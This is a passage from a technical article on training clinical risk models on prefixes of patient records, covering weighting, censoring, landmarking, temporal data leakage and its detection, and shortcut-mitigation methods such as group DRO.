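Chen's general advice is to make training resemble use. Cutting sequences at the recorded steps suits a model that runs whenever new data arrive. But a hospital that runs its model every hour makes many predictions some time after the latest measurement. If every training example ends with a fresh measurement, the model never learns how much weight to give a pulse reading that is five hours old. Cutting at recorded steps also takes more examples from periods when staff are worried, because they measure more often then.

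The alternative is to cut sequences at set times, as Kim, Lai and Zhang do when they extend their work on tabular foundation models (general-purpose models for data in tables) to growing sequences. They set a grid of prediction times and use a person at a given time only if the person is still under observation and has not had the event. The model receives the latest value of each input, its average so far, the prediction time and, in some versions, the time since the last observation. They pair each prediction time with every later time on the grid, so a grid of ten intervals can produce 36 examples from one person.

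Censoring causes events to be over-represented among the known outcomes, because confirming that someone did not have the event by month 12 requires 12 months of follow-up, while confirming an event at month 4 requires only four. Kim, Lai and Zhang correct for this by giving each observed event less weight. If 80% of people are still uncensored at month 4 and 60% at month 12, an event at month 4 counts as 0.6/0.8, or three quarters, of an example.

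Prefix training can still fail if most of the prefixes end late in the sequence. In Case A of the ten-step example, a model that isn't given the step number predicts "no event" at every early step unless more than a quarter of its training examples end before step ten. A developer who cuts sequences mainly in their last hours, because most events happen then, could therefore get the same failure as with final-only training.

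Developers of models for business processes, such as insurance claims, face the same choices. They commonly build a "prefix log", a table with a row for each prefix of each case. To keep the table manageable, they may set a maximum prefix length or keep only some prefixes, such as every fifth one. Keeping every fifth prefix preserves the spread of prediction times better, because a maximum length removes all the later ones.

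### Weighting the prefixes

Write ℓ_i^(m) for the penalty on the prediction for patient i at step m. Training on every prefix minimises

L_all = Σ_i Σ_m ℓ_i^(m)

Like L_use, this gives a patient with 30 steps ten times the weight of a patient with three. Drawing one random prefix per patient in each epoch instead minimises, on average,

L_random = Σ_i (1/M_i) Σ_m ℓ_i^(m)

Every patient now has the same total weight. This prevents a few long stays from dominating the loss, but it can badly distort the predicted risks. Suppose 100 patients have measurements that look alike on the first day. Ten die after three daily measurements, and 90 go home after 30 measurements, so the risk of dying during the stay is 10%. In L_random, the first-day prefixes have a total weight of 10 × 1/3 = 3.33 for the patients who die and 90 × 1/30 = 3 for the others. The model would learn a first-day risk of 3.33/6.33,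 or 53%.

This happens because the length of a random prefix depends on the length of the full record, since longer records offer more lengths to draw from. Random prefixes therefore do not meet Chen's condition for safe training on sequences of different lengths. Multiplying the loss on each drawn prefix by M_i restores the weights of L_all and brings the first-day risk back to 10%. Developers can also draw a day at random from the distribution of real prediction times and use only the patients still in hospital on that day.

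If long stays still have too much influence, it is safer to give day 20 less weight than day 1 for every patient. These weights depend only on what staff know at the time, whereas M_i depends on how the stay will end. Sherman and colleagues' AUROC rose when they drew equal numbers of examples from each stay, so the distortion may matter less to a developer who only wants to rank patients.

### Rare and distant events

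Prefix training also lowers the share of positive examples. Suppose 100 patients each stay for ten days and five of them die. Final-only training has 100 examples, five of them positive. If the model instead predicts every hour whether the patient will die within 24 hours, prefix training has 24,000 examples, of which 120, or 0.5%, are positive.

A low proportion of positive labels may match the true proportion on the ward, but it can make a network hard to train. Yèche and colleagues encountered an extreme form of this problem with survival models that estimate the hazard, the probability that the event happens in a given future interval if it has not happened before. Each prediction has a label for every future interval, and at most one is positive. In intensive-care records with thousands of steps, some models failed to converge.

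Part of their solution was to start the network with sensible outputs. If ȳ_k is the average label for interval k, they set the starting value of the output for that interval to

b_k = log( ȳ_k / (1 − ȳ_k) )

For an average label of 0.001, b_k is −6.9, and the network starts by predicting 0.1% instead of 50%. They also trained the models only on intervals within the prediction window. They argue that in long sequences, distant events that are hard to predict dominate the loss and interfere with learning about near ones. The median sequence has 50 steps in the version of MIMIC-III they used and 275 in HiRID, a Swiss intensive-care database, compared with three and five in two datasets that survival researchers often use.

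Temporal label smoothing reduces the certainty of labels far from the event. For example, a step one hour before death could have a label close to 1, and a step 22 hours before could have a label of 0.6. Yèche and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 for models that predict whether an event will occur within a fixed window. Their later version for survival models spreads the time of the event over a range that is wider for steps further from the event. With this version, the survival models matched the fixed-window models at individual time steps.

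Smoothing can mislead staff who read the output as a probability. A model trained on labels of 0.6 for patients who will all die within the window learns to predict 0.6 for them, so its outputs need recalibration. Smoothing may also make the model learn less from faint early signals, which would undermine the purpose of prefix training, though Yèche and colleagues did not set out to test this.

Another way to balance the classes is to discard most of the negative examples, but this too requires recalibration. Most early prefixes are negative, so discarding negatives at random from the whole dataset also shifts the training set towards late prefixes from patients who die.

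### Splitting people between training and test data

Developers should divide the patients into training and test groups before cutting their records into prefixes. If they cut first and then divide the prefixes at random, the clinic patient's second prefix might go into the training set and the third into the test set. The model would then train on the visits at months 0 and 6 with a label of seven months. A network that memorised this patient could infer that the event happens at month 13 and predict the third prefix's label correctly without having learned anything about the disease. The same applies to the validation data used to decide when to stop training.

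A system that will serve the same people again needs a different split. In *Towards An Efficient LLM Training Paradigm for CTR Prediction*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) study models that predict whether a user will like an item from the user's past choices. They split each dataset by date, training on the earliest 80% of interactions and testing on the latest 10%. Training on the test users' earlier choices is legitimate here because the service would have them too, but the same approach would not be legitimate for a hospital model meant for new patients.

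### Landmarking

Statisticians had a similar method, called landmarking, before deep survival models existed. Kim, Lai and Zhang trace it to a 2007 paper by van Houwelingen. Researchers choose landmark times, such as months 5, 10 and 15 after the first visit. At each one, they keep only the people who have not yet had the event and use the information available by then to fit an ordinary survival model to the remaining time.

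At month 5, the clinic patient's record contains only the visit at month 0, and the event is eight months away. At month 10, the record contains all three visits, and the event is three months away. The patient is absent from the data for month 15. Unlike Chen's procedure, landmarking uses the same times for everyone, so a patient with many visits supplies no more examples than another followed for just as long.

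Researchers can fit a separate model at each landmark or combine the data and fit one model that takes the landmark time as an input. Fitting separate models prevents early steps from being confused with late ones, but the later models have less training data because people leave. In the catheter study, this caused the models for individual days to overfit from day 10 onwards.

Kim, Lai and Zhang compared landmark models with Dynamic-DeepHit and several other models on six small datasets, most with a few hundred people. The two landmark models, one a Cox regression and the other a random forest, both had a concordance index of 0.652, and Dynamic-DeepHit had 0.639. The difference was much larger for the integrated Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities averaged over time. The landmark random forest scored 0.149 and Dynamic-DeepHit scored 0.381. Predicting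 50% for everyone would score about 0.25.

Training the survival predictions only on final steps could produce such poor probabilities, but so could a shortage of data. DeepHit, which uses only the first set of measurements and so has no prefixes to learn from, was also among the weakest models in the larger comparison of small datasets. A joint model, which describes how the measurements change over time together with the risk of the event, had the best concordance index on the six datasets, 0.712.

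### Sampling windows at other times

Sliding windows, which Lauritsen and colleagues used in one of their framings, sample prediction times much as prefix training does. The inputs are always the same size, which makes it harder for a model to use record length as a shortcut, but they leave out anything older than the window.

Yuan and colleagues propose two ways to improve studies that start from people with and without the event, one of which is to randomise the lookback time, the time between the data and the event. This samples the period before the event evenly only if the longest lookback plus the length of the data window exceeds the time over which the inputs change. In their childbirth study, which always used a lookback of three months, lookback times would have to reach more than eight or nine months before the birth.

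Person-time sampling takes several windows from each person and weights them by how common the event is. If half the people in a study have a disease that affects 1% of the population, each window from a healthy person needs 99 times the weight of a window from a patient. Yuan and colleagues note that choosing sicker people for comparison would shorten the period the windows have to cover, though it would probably make the two groups harder to tell apart.

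Randomised lookback still counts back from the outcome, so it controls how far cases are from the event rather than when the model makes predictions. If a clinic runs its model only at a first appointment, evenly spread lookback times do not reproduce that timing. A fixed starting date, such as the January date in the childbirth study, matches a moment that staff can identify at the time. The article's main experiments tested only this remedy.

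### Target replication

Lipton and colleagues introduced target replication in *Learning to Diagnose with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). Their networks read measurements from intensive care and predicted 128 diagnoses. (An LSTM is a recurrent network with memory cells that help it retain information.) The method copies the final label to every step and adds the average loss over all T steps to the loss at the last step:

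L = α × (1/T) Σ_t ℓ(ŷ^(t), y) + (1 − α) × ℓ(ŷ^(T), y)

Here ŷ^(t) is the prediction at step t, y is the final label, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 gives final-only training, and setting it to 1 weights every step equally within a patient's record. With 50 steps and an α of 0.5, the last step has a weight of 0.51 and each earlier step 0.01. In Case A of the ten-step example, a model that isn't given the step number would keep predicting "no event" at the early steps until α exceeded 0.28.

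Copying the label works when the correct answer is the same throughout the stay, as it is for many diagnoses. It would be wrong for death within 24 hours, where the correct answer changes during the stay, so that task needs Chen's arithmetic. Target replication can also distort probabilities as L_random does, because each patient's steps share a fixed total weight.

Lipton and colleagues report that target replication improved every metric, sped up learning and reduced overfitting. In networks also trained on extra diagnoses, it raised the AUROC pooled over all diagnoses from 0.8365 to 0.8470 with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Without dropout, however, the AUROC rose only from 0.8351 to 0.8391, and two of the other four scores fell slightly.

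This experiment comes close to directly comparing final-only and prefix training, because it used the same networks and records and changed only the loss. The scores, however, measure predictions from complete records. The networks with target replication also reached correct diagnoses earlier in the stay, but the researchers examined this through individual examples and did not measure AUROC at each hour. The experiment is therefore better evidence that prefix training does not harm final predictions than of how much it improves early ones. The clinical-notes experiment is stronger evidence on early performance, although both of its versions trained on some prefixes.

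*Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (2016) used the method again, with 429 diagnoses, to help a network pass information across long sequences. A loss at step 3 reaches the network's early calculations directly, while a loss at step 50 has to pass back through all the steps in between. Late features were not the reason for the method.

### Computing every prefix in one pass

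A causal network, in which the output at each step depends only on that step and earlier ones, can train on every prefix of a 50-step record by processing only 50 steps. Reading each prefix separately would mean processing 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 steps. A recurrent network is already causal, and a transformer can be made causal with a mask that stops each step from attending to later ones. Developers then attach a prediction and a loss to every step, as in the verifiers that score a solution at every token.

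Lin and colleagues measured how much time this saves when training a language model to recommend films, books and music. The usual method uses a separate prompt for each choice to be predicted, with the 20 previous choices as context. In Llama 3, those 20 choices take up about 700 tokens, and the model processes most of them again for the next prompt. The new method predicts up to 50 choices in one prompt and limits the context for each prediction to the 20 choices before it. The table compares the two methods, with training times in hours.

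| Dataset | Separate prompts: AUROC | Time | 50 per prompt, uncorrected: AUROC | 50 per prompt, corrected: AUROC | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.8110 | 69.6 | 0.8043 | 0.8104 | 5.4 |
| Amazon CDs | 0.8596 | 37.8 | 0.8394 | 0.8601 | 3.4 |
| Amazon Kindle | 0.8689 | 70.5 | 0.8654 | 0.8692 | 5.3 |

The corrected version cut training time by more than 90% with almost no change in AUROC. The uncorrected version performed worse because training differed from use in two ways. Most of the drop in performance came from the position of the predictions, which the model made at many points in the prompt during training but only at the end in use. Researchers corrected this by replacing absolute positions with relative distances.

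Stacking layers caused the other mismatch. In the first layer, each choice draws on the 20 before it. In the second layer, each of those 20 already carries information from the 20 before it, so the model trains on a longer history than it will have in use. Lin and colleagues call this leakage, although the extra information comes from the past. Their correction partly resets the older context to its initial state.

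### How later inputs can reach earlier predictions

One-pass training allows a more serious error. The whole record is in memory, so a coding mistake can let the inputs from hour 71 affect the prediction at hour 6. The model would then have the magical feature at every step. Its training loss would be very low, and it would also score very well on early steps if the developer computed those scores in one pass over complete test records. It would fail on the ward because the inputs from hour 71 would not be available at hour 6.

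The error can be easy to miss. In Chen's description of Dynamic-DeepHit, the recurrent network receives each set of measurements together with the time until the next set. This is legitimate because the model uses the resulting summary only after the next set has arrived. But if a developer trained on every prefix at once by making a prediction from each summary, the prediction at hour 6 would have access to the 14-hour gap before the next measurement. Staff at hour 6 do not know how long that gap will be, and its length is a clue to how ill the patient is.

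Later observations can also affect the prediction for a prefix through scaling each record by its own overall mean, filling a missing value from a later measurement, or using a bidirectional network, which also reads the record backwards. A transformer's mask does not prevent any of these.

### Testing by altering later inputs

The test is to change an input late in the sequence and check that all earlier outputs stay the same. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, apply it to language models. They run a model on two sequences that differ only in the last token, and compare the internal values h at all earlier positions in each layer ℓ:

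Δ_ℓ = max | h_ℓ(first sequence) − h_ℓ(second sequence) |

In a correct model, Δ_ℓ should be exactly zero in every layer. The error starts at the first layer where Δ_ℓ is nonzero. The test requires no training or labels.

To check the test, the researchers deliberately added 192 faults to eight public models. The test found every fault and identified the right layer each time. Inspecting the attention masks found none, because the faults were not in the masks. In a smaller comparison with 96 faults, checking only the final outputs also detected every fault but could not locate any of them. This simpler check is enough for a developer who only needs to know whether a model leaks.

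The test then found an unintended fault in two released language models, Zamba2-1.2B and Nemotron-H-8B. Both process text in chunks and pass a summary from one chunk to the next. The code combined these summaries incorrectly, which let later text affect earlier positions, starting exactly at the first chunk boundary (position 256 in Zamba2 and 128 in Nemotron-H). Correcting the code reduced this effect to zero. The fault was in the standard PyTorch code, and the researchers did not test the faster GPU code that many production systems use.

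Kim, Hong and colleagues originally tested models on sequences of 48 tokens. Those tests would have missed this fault because each sequence fits into one chunk. To reveal the fault, a test sequence must be longer than any chunk or window in the model. A hospital should likewise test its longest records as well as typical ones.

A difference of zero can also be misleading. Three versions of another model, Falcon-H1, passed the test, but further checks showed they had loaded incorrectly and gave the same output for any input. The researchers now accept a pass only if the test also detects a fault they add to the same loaded model.

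Very small differences may be rounding errors rather than leaks, so the researchers varied the size of the change to the later input to tell them apart. In Zamba2, the effect on earlier positions grew from about 0.00003 to 0.0075 as the change grew from 0.0001 to 1. In another model, Granite, the effect stayed near 0.00001 throughout, so they did not count it as a leak.

For the patient with appendicitis, a developer would replace the measurements at hour 71 and check whether the predictions at hours 0, 6, 20 and 50 change. Dropout must be off, since it makes outputs vary at random. The developer should change the raw record, before any scaling or filling of missing values, because testing the network alone would miss leaks in those steps. The developer should then repeat the test with changes at hours 20 and 50, since a leak may reach back only one step.

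Altering values does not reveal whether the model has access to the length of the record, because the length stays the same. To check this, the developer can delete everything after hour 6 and see whether the prediction for hour 6 changes. Small changes are harder to interpret with this test, because the computer may carry out the two calculations differently. When Kim, Hong and colleagues compared two ways of running the same audio model, the outputs differed by about 0.0002.

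## Other repairs and what they leave unsolved

Prefix training works only if each shortened record shows what staff would have known at that moment, and if that information helps predict the outcome. When either condition fails, cutting the records at more points does not help.

### What prefix training cannot repair

A record still contains any input computed from later observations, no matter how short the developer cuts it. Korkmaz demonstrates this with simulated data on 40 people, each measured three times, with inputs that were mostly noise. A logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.54, which rose to 0.92 when Korkmaz added to every row the share of that person's three outcomes that were positive. The split between training and test data did not cause the increase, because it kept each person's rows together. Keeping only each person's first row would not have removed the leak, because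 that row also contains the added value.

An input in the research data can also arrive late, or not at all, on the ward. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) followed a model that estimates each day whether a hospital patient will develop a *C. difficile* infection of the bowel. The model had trained on three random days from each stay, a form of prefix training. Its AUROC was 0.778 on past records and 0.767 when it ran live for a year, a difference well within the margin of error. Its Brier score, for which lower is better, worsened more clearly, from 0.163 to 0.189.

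Ötles and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences in how the hospital's systems delivered the data and much less to changes in patients or care. The research database received most entries between a day and a week after staff made them, so the live model needed a separate feed with a delay of up to eight hours. Staff may also backdate vital signs, which makes the readings look available earlier than they were.

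Finally, the early data may contain little information. Lê and colleagues trained models on student activity logs for each weekly cutoff, and the best AUROC was 0.715 at day 7 and 0.860 at day 56. A better algorithm might improve the day 7 figure somewhat, but no training method can extract information that the first week's logs do not contain. With so little information, a sound model predicts something close to the average risk. The developer can only collect better early data or start predicting later.

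### Rebuilding the inputs as they stood

The direct remedy for leakage is to reconstruct what the system would have contained at each prediction time. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EHR2Trace*, describe software that stores two times for each event in a medical record: when it happened and when the information became available. The software can then include an event e in a prediction at time τ only if

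t_event(e) ≤ τ and t_available(e) ≤ τ

In one of their examples, staff took a blood sample 40.1 hours after admission, and the vitamin B12 result arrived at 48.1 hours. A model making a prediction at 44.1 hours must not receive that result, even though the sample was taken earlier. Such delays are common. In a public sample of MIMIC-IV, the information for 71% of timestamped events became available only after the event.

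The researchers also measured the effect of ignoring the delay. They trained models to predict a stand-in for mortality from either correctly filtered histories or histories with backdated diagnoses.

| Training histories | Test histories | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered by availability | Filtered by availability | 0.829 |
| Backdated diagnoses | Filtered by availability | 0.642 |
| Backdated diagnoses | Backdated diagnoses | 0.965 |

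A developer who used backdated data throughout would see 0.965 and prefer that model, even though it performs much worse than the other under realistic conditions. Filtering only the test data would reveal the problem but not fix it, because the model would still have learned to depend on the diagnoses.

#### Filter first, then summarise

The order of the steps matters as much as the filter. Suppose the patient with appendicitis had pulse readings of 88, 92, 104, 121 and 138 at hours 0, 6, 20, 50 and 71, and the model uses the highest pulse so far as an input. At hour 6, that input should be 92.

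If the software computes the maximum first, it writes 138 into a new column in all five rows. It then deletes the rows dated after hour 6. The two remaining rows have legitimate timestamps, so the finished table looks clean, but both still contain the 138 from hour 71. Lê and colleagues avoid this by cutting the source tables first:

inputs at time t = summarise( cut at t( records ) )

The same rule applies to averages, counts and the overall means that developers use to scale inputs.

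Lê and colleagues measured the effect of breaking such rules by letting later information into their day-7 predictions. The AUROC of a random forest rose from 0.715 to 0.967. Adding only later submissions and marks raised it to 0.962. Both inflated figures are higher than the best result from eight weeks of data without later information.

#### How much the timestamps matter

The effect is not always so large. *EarlyDx* (2026) is a benchmark in which models generate emergency patients' diagnoses from the data available at admission. Its main version filters this data by the time of each event. Filtering laboratory results and radiology reports by storage time instead removed 19.3% of the radiology reports and changed the input for about a quarter of the visits, but the main model's F1 score fell only from 0.546 to 0.512. Albu and colleagues accept that some small leaks may do little harm,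 but recommend handling timestamps correctly from the start.

A modest average can hide very bad cases. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), a paper on AI agents that search medical records, found one in an existing benchmark. The task was to predict, 24 hours after admission, whether a patient would die in hospital. The input included a discharge summary that recorded the death. The summary was dated midnight, before the prediction time, but the hospital had stored it 16 hours after the prediction time. The benchmark also grouped neighbouring measurements and selected each group by its start time, so a group that began just before the prediction time could include measurements taken after it.

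#### Where reconstruction fails

Reconstruction is impossible if nobody recorded when information became available. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026) used daily clinical assessment forms in which all 585,791 entries were timestamped 14:00, the reference time of the 24-hour period each form described rather than the time when staff filled it in. The study reported results with the other clinical data cut off either six or 24 hours before the reference time of the form being predicted. An earlier cutoff reduces the overlap with the period under assessment but leaves the model with older data, and it cannot show when staff could have read the previous form.

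When the availability time is missing, *EHR2Trace* substitutes the event time and flags the substitution so that researchers can exclude those events. Excluding them is safer but may discard many legitimate inputs.

Even with accurate timestamps, developers must still decide which patients to include in the data. If a model makes predictions during a hospital stay, Albu and colleagues warn against excluding patients who later died. For a model meant for cardiac patients, they suggest selecting patients by the reason for admission, or starting predictions when a patient arrives on the cardiology ward. They also warn against correcting every error in the training data by hand, because the live system will still contain such errors and a model trained on cleaner data may do worse with them.

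Nor does reconstruction remove late features such as the comfort-care note, which pass both timing rules.

### Hiding recent steps or whole inputs

A developer can instead hide part of each training record at random, such as the last few steps or the comfort-care field, so that the model has to reduce its loss using what remains. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a related method that removes important features during further training so that the model learns to use others.

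A developer who hides recent steps may also need to change the label. Hiding the last two steps of the appendicitis record leaves the model with data up to hour 20. The answer to the 24-hour question was yes at hour 71 but no at hour 20, when the patient still had 52 hours to live. Keeping the old label would teach the model to overestimate risk at hour 20. Recomputing it turns the method into prefix training. The old label is appropriate only if the input also shows that the latest data are 51 hours old. Training on such inputs could prepare the model for a ward where measurements sometimes fail to arrive.

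Hiding an input can also waste valid information. In Case A of the ten-step example, the flag at step ten is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise. If the developer sets the flag to 0 in more than a quarter of the training examples, chosen at random, most training examples with a positive signal and a flag of 0 come from patients with the event. The model therefore predicts an event for that combination. Accuracy at steps one to nine rises from 50% to 80%. At step ten it falls from 100% to 90%, because the model now predicts an event for patients with a positive signal even when their flag is 0, which rules out the event.

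| Treatment of the flag in Case A | Steps 1–9 | Step 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always visible | 50% | 100% | 55% |
| Often replaced with 0 | 80% | 90% | 81% |
| Often replaced with a separate "unknown" code | 80% | 100% | 82% |
| Deleted | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The separate code works only if the hospital's system also uses it for a field that nobody has filled in yet. These figures are calculations for a very simple model, and a real network may respond less neatly.

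The closest experimental evidence comes from Badran and Preisach, who hid the answers that their models of student knowledge could copy. They also tested a broader method that stopped an attention network from using anything in the other rows of the same question, including which skills they involved. On the original ASSISTments data, the broader method lowered the AUROC from 0.733 to 0.719, whereas hiding only the answer raised it. With duplicated skills, the broader method raised the AUROC from 0.636 to 0.737, but hiding only the answer raised it more.

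A likely explanation is that the broader block also removed useful information about the question. Badran and Preisach hid a known leak in the same places during training and use. Their results therefore favour precise hiding over broad hiding but do not measure the effect of hiding recent steps at random.

### Predicting the next observation

A network can also learn from early steps by predicting what comes next. Dynamic-DeepHit includes such a term in its loss. For one patient with m steps, Chen writes it as an average of

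ζ( û^(p), u^(p) ) for p = 2, …, m

where u^(p) is the actual set of inputs at step p, û^(p) is the network's prediction of it from earlier steps, and ζ measures the error, for example as a squared distance. The part of the network that produces û^(p) can be a small separate network, which receives the summary of the history and the time until the next step. The survival prediction does not use this part.

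This loss helps the recurrent network retain early measurements but does not train the output networks to use them. The ten-step example shows that better memory is not enough. The logistic regression receives the early signal directly at every step, so it has a perfect record of that signal, but in Case A it still predicts "no event" at all the early steps.

The hidden state may also retain the wrong information. Retaining a measurement that helps predict the next pulse reading reduces this loss, but retaining a faint sign that predicts death and none of the later measurements does not. Giving this loss more weight could even use up capacity needed to predict the outcome.

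Chen explains the loss but does not compare models trained with and without it. The most plausible way to use it is to train the recurrent network to predict the next observation, then train the output networks on prefixes, where the late field is usually blank and the networks have to predict the outcome from the history.

### Remedies from shortcut research

Researchers who study shortcuts in images have developed several methods that target the examples where a shortcut fails. Many of these methods first group the data by label and suspected shortcut. For hospital data, the four groups would be patients who died with a comfort-care note, died without one, survived with one, and survived without one.

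Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over f: max_g L_g(f)

If the model predicts death from the note alone, its loss is high on patients who died without a note, so training concentrates on them. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that this method can fail when a large network memorises the small groups. Developers therefore combine it with strong penalties on large weights or stop training early.

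Another method, Just Train Twice, does not need group labels for training. It trains a first model, then gives more weight to the examples that model gets wrong when training the final model, on the assumption that the shortcut fails in those examples. Deep feature reweighting, or last-layer retraining, retrains only the final layer of a trained network, using a small set with equal numbers from each group. It relies on the earlier layers having already learned the useful features.

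#### A comparison with few counterexamples

Delzer and Bender tested several remedies on image networks that had learned shortcuts. Most of their datasets had 800 training images, with eight in each of the smallest groups. The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups, so a model that relies entirely on the shortcut scores about 50%. The last column shows counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered versions of the training images so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

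| Task and shortcut | Smallest training group | No repair | Last layer | Group DRO | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 8 | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; watermark | 8 | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
| Cancer in tissue; colour tint | 8 | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.7% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 93 | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

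Delzer and Bender found that altering images gave the highest average in six of the nine dataset versions they tested, but made no difference on another version of the cancer data. Last-layer retraining did relatively well on the follicles, which they attribute to the larger balanced set. The comparison may understate what group DRO can do, because they applied it to networks that had already learned the shortcut, while developers normally use it from the start of training. Most datasets also had only two validation images in each of the smallest groups, too few to choose settings reliably.

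Eight examples may also misrepresent the group they come from. For instance, if all eight patients who died without a comfort-care note had died suddenly, a model that concentrated on them would learn little about slow deterioration. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tries to account for this problem.

The need for group labels is another obstacle. An automatic method of finding them failed on four of Delzer and Bender's nine dataset versions. *ProME* (2026), a newer method, trains without group labels but still uses them in its validation data. A hospital that already suspects a particular field can get these labels more easily, because the record shows whether and when staff filled in that field, but an unknown shortcut remains difficult.

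#### When there are no counterexamples

All these methods have trouble if the shortcut never fails in training. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) tested this by removing the counterexamples, such as pictures of waterbirds on land, from three standard datasets and measuring accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Penalty on named shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
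| Waterbirds | 43.2% | 38.9% | 57.9% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 9.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% |
| CivilComments (offensive text) | 18.6% | 18.7% | 31.3% |

Group DRO did no better than ordinary training. The last method identifies likely shortcuts from the model's weights, then penalises the final layer if it associates them more with one class than another. It helped on two datasets without any counterexamples. But this kind of penalty would work poorly in a hospital, because the comfort-care note does indicate danger at hour 71.

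Chen's magical feature creates the same situation. In a final-only training set, the patients with the feature are exactly those who die, so two of the four groups are empty. Just Train Twice therefore has no errors to upweight, and nobody can assemble a balanced set for retraining the last layer.

Some earlier prefixes supply the missing examples. For the patient with appendicitis, the late field is blank at hours 6, 20 and 50. The shortcut "blank means no death" gives the right answer to the 24-hour question at hours 6 and 20 but the wrong one at hour 50, because the patient dies 22 hours later. Useful counterexamples therefore come from the period after the event enters the prediction window and before the late feature appears. Unlike artificially altered images, these prefixes are real records with correct labels.

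Once a developer has these prefixes, group methods can give them extra weight if they are rare. The model then needs recalibration, as it does after other ways of balancing the classes. Extra weight on patients who survived despite a comfort-care note could also make the model rely too little on the note at hour 71. If the groups are hours of the stay, group DRO may concentrate on the first hour only because no model can predict well that early.

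*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) uses group DRO for a related problem, in which the available inputs change. Its groups are the combinations of tests that doctors ordered, since ordering habits may shift after training. This suits a hospital where some inputs are often missing, provided the training data contain every combination that will occur in use.

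### Matching the repair to the source

The choice depends mainly on whether the input exists at the prediction time.

| Source of the problem | Suitable repair | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Billing codes added after discharge | Delete them, or use codes from earlier admissions | New patients have no earlier codes |
| Totals over a whole record | Cut the source tables, then recompute | A running count can still act as a shortcut without prefix training |
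| Results and notes stored after the event | Filter by availability time | Some databases do not record it |
| Orders and notes that reflect staff suspicion | Keep them and train on prefixes, with extra weight on rare cases before the order | Early measurements may contain little signal |
| One answer copied into several rows | Hide the answer within the question, in training and in use | The developer must know which rows belong together |
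| Inputs that may be missing in use | Hide them at random with an "unknown" code, or use group DRO over combinations of inputs | Some combinations may be absent from training |

Developers should rebuild the inputs before creating prefixes. If a table already contains a total or a discharge code, every prefix cut from it will contain that leaked information too.
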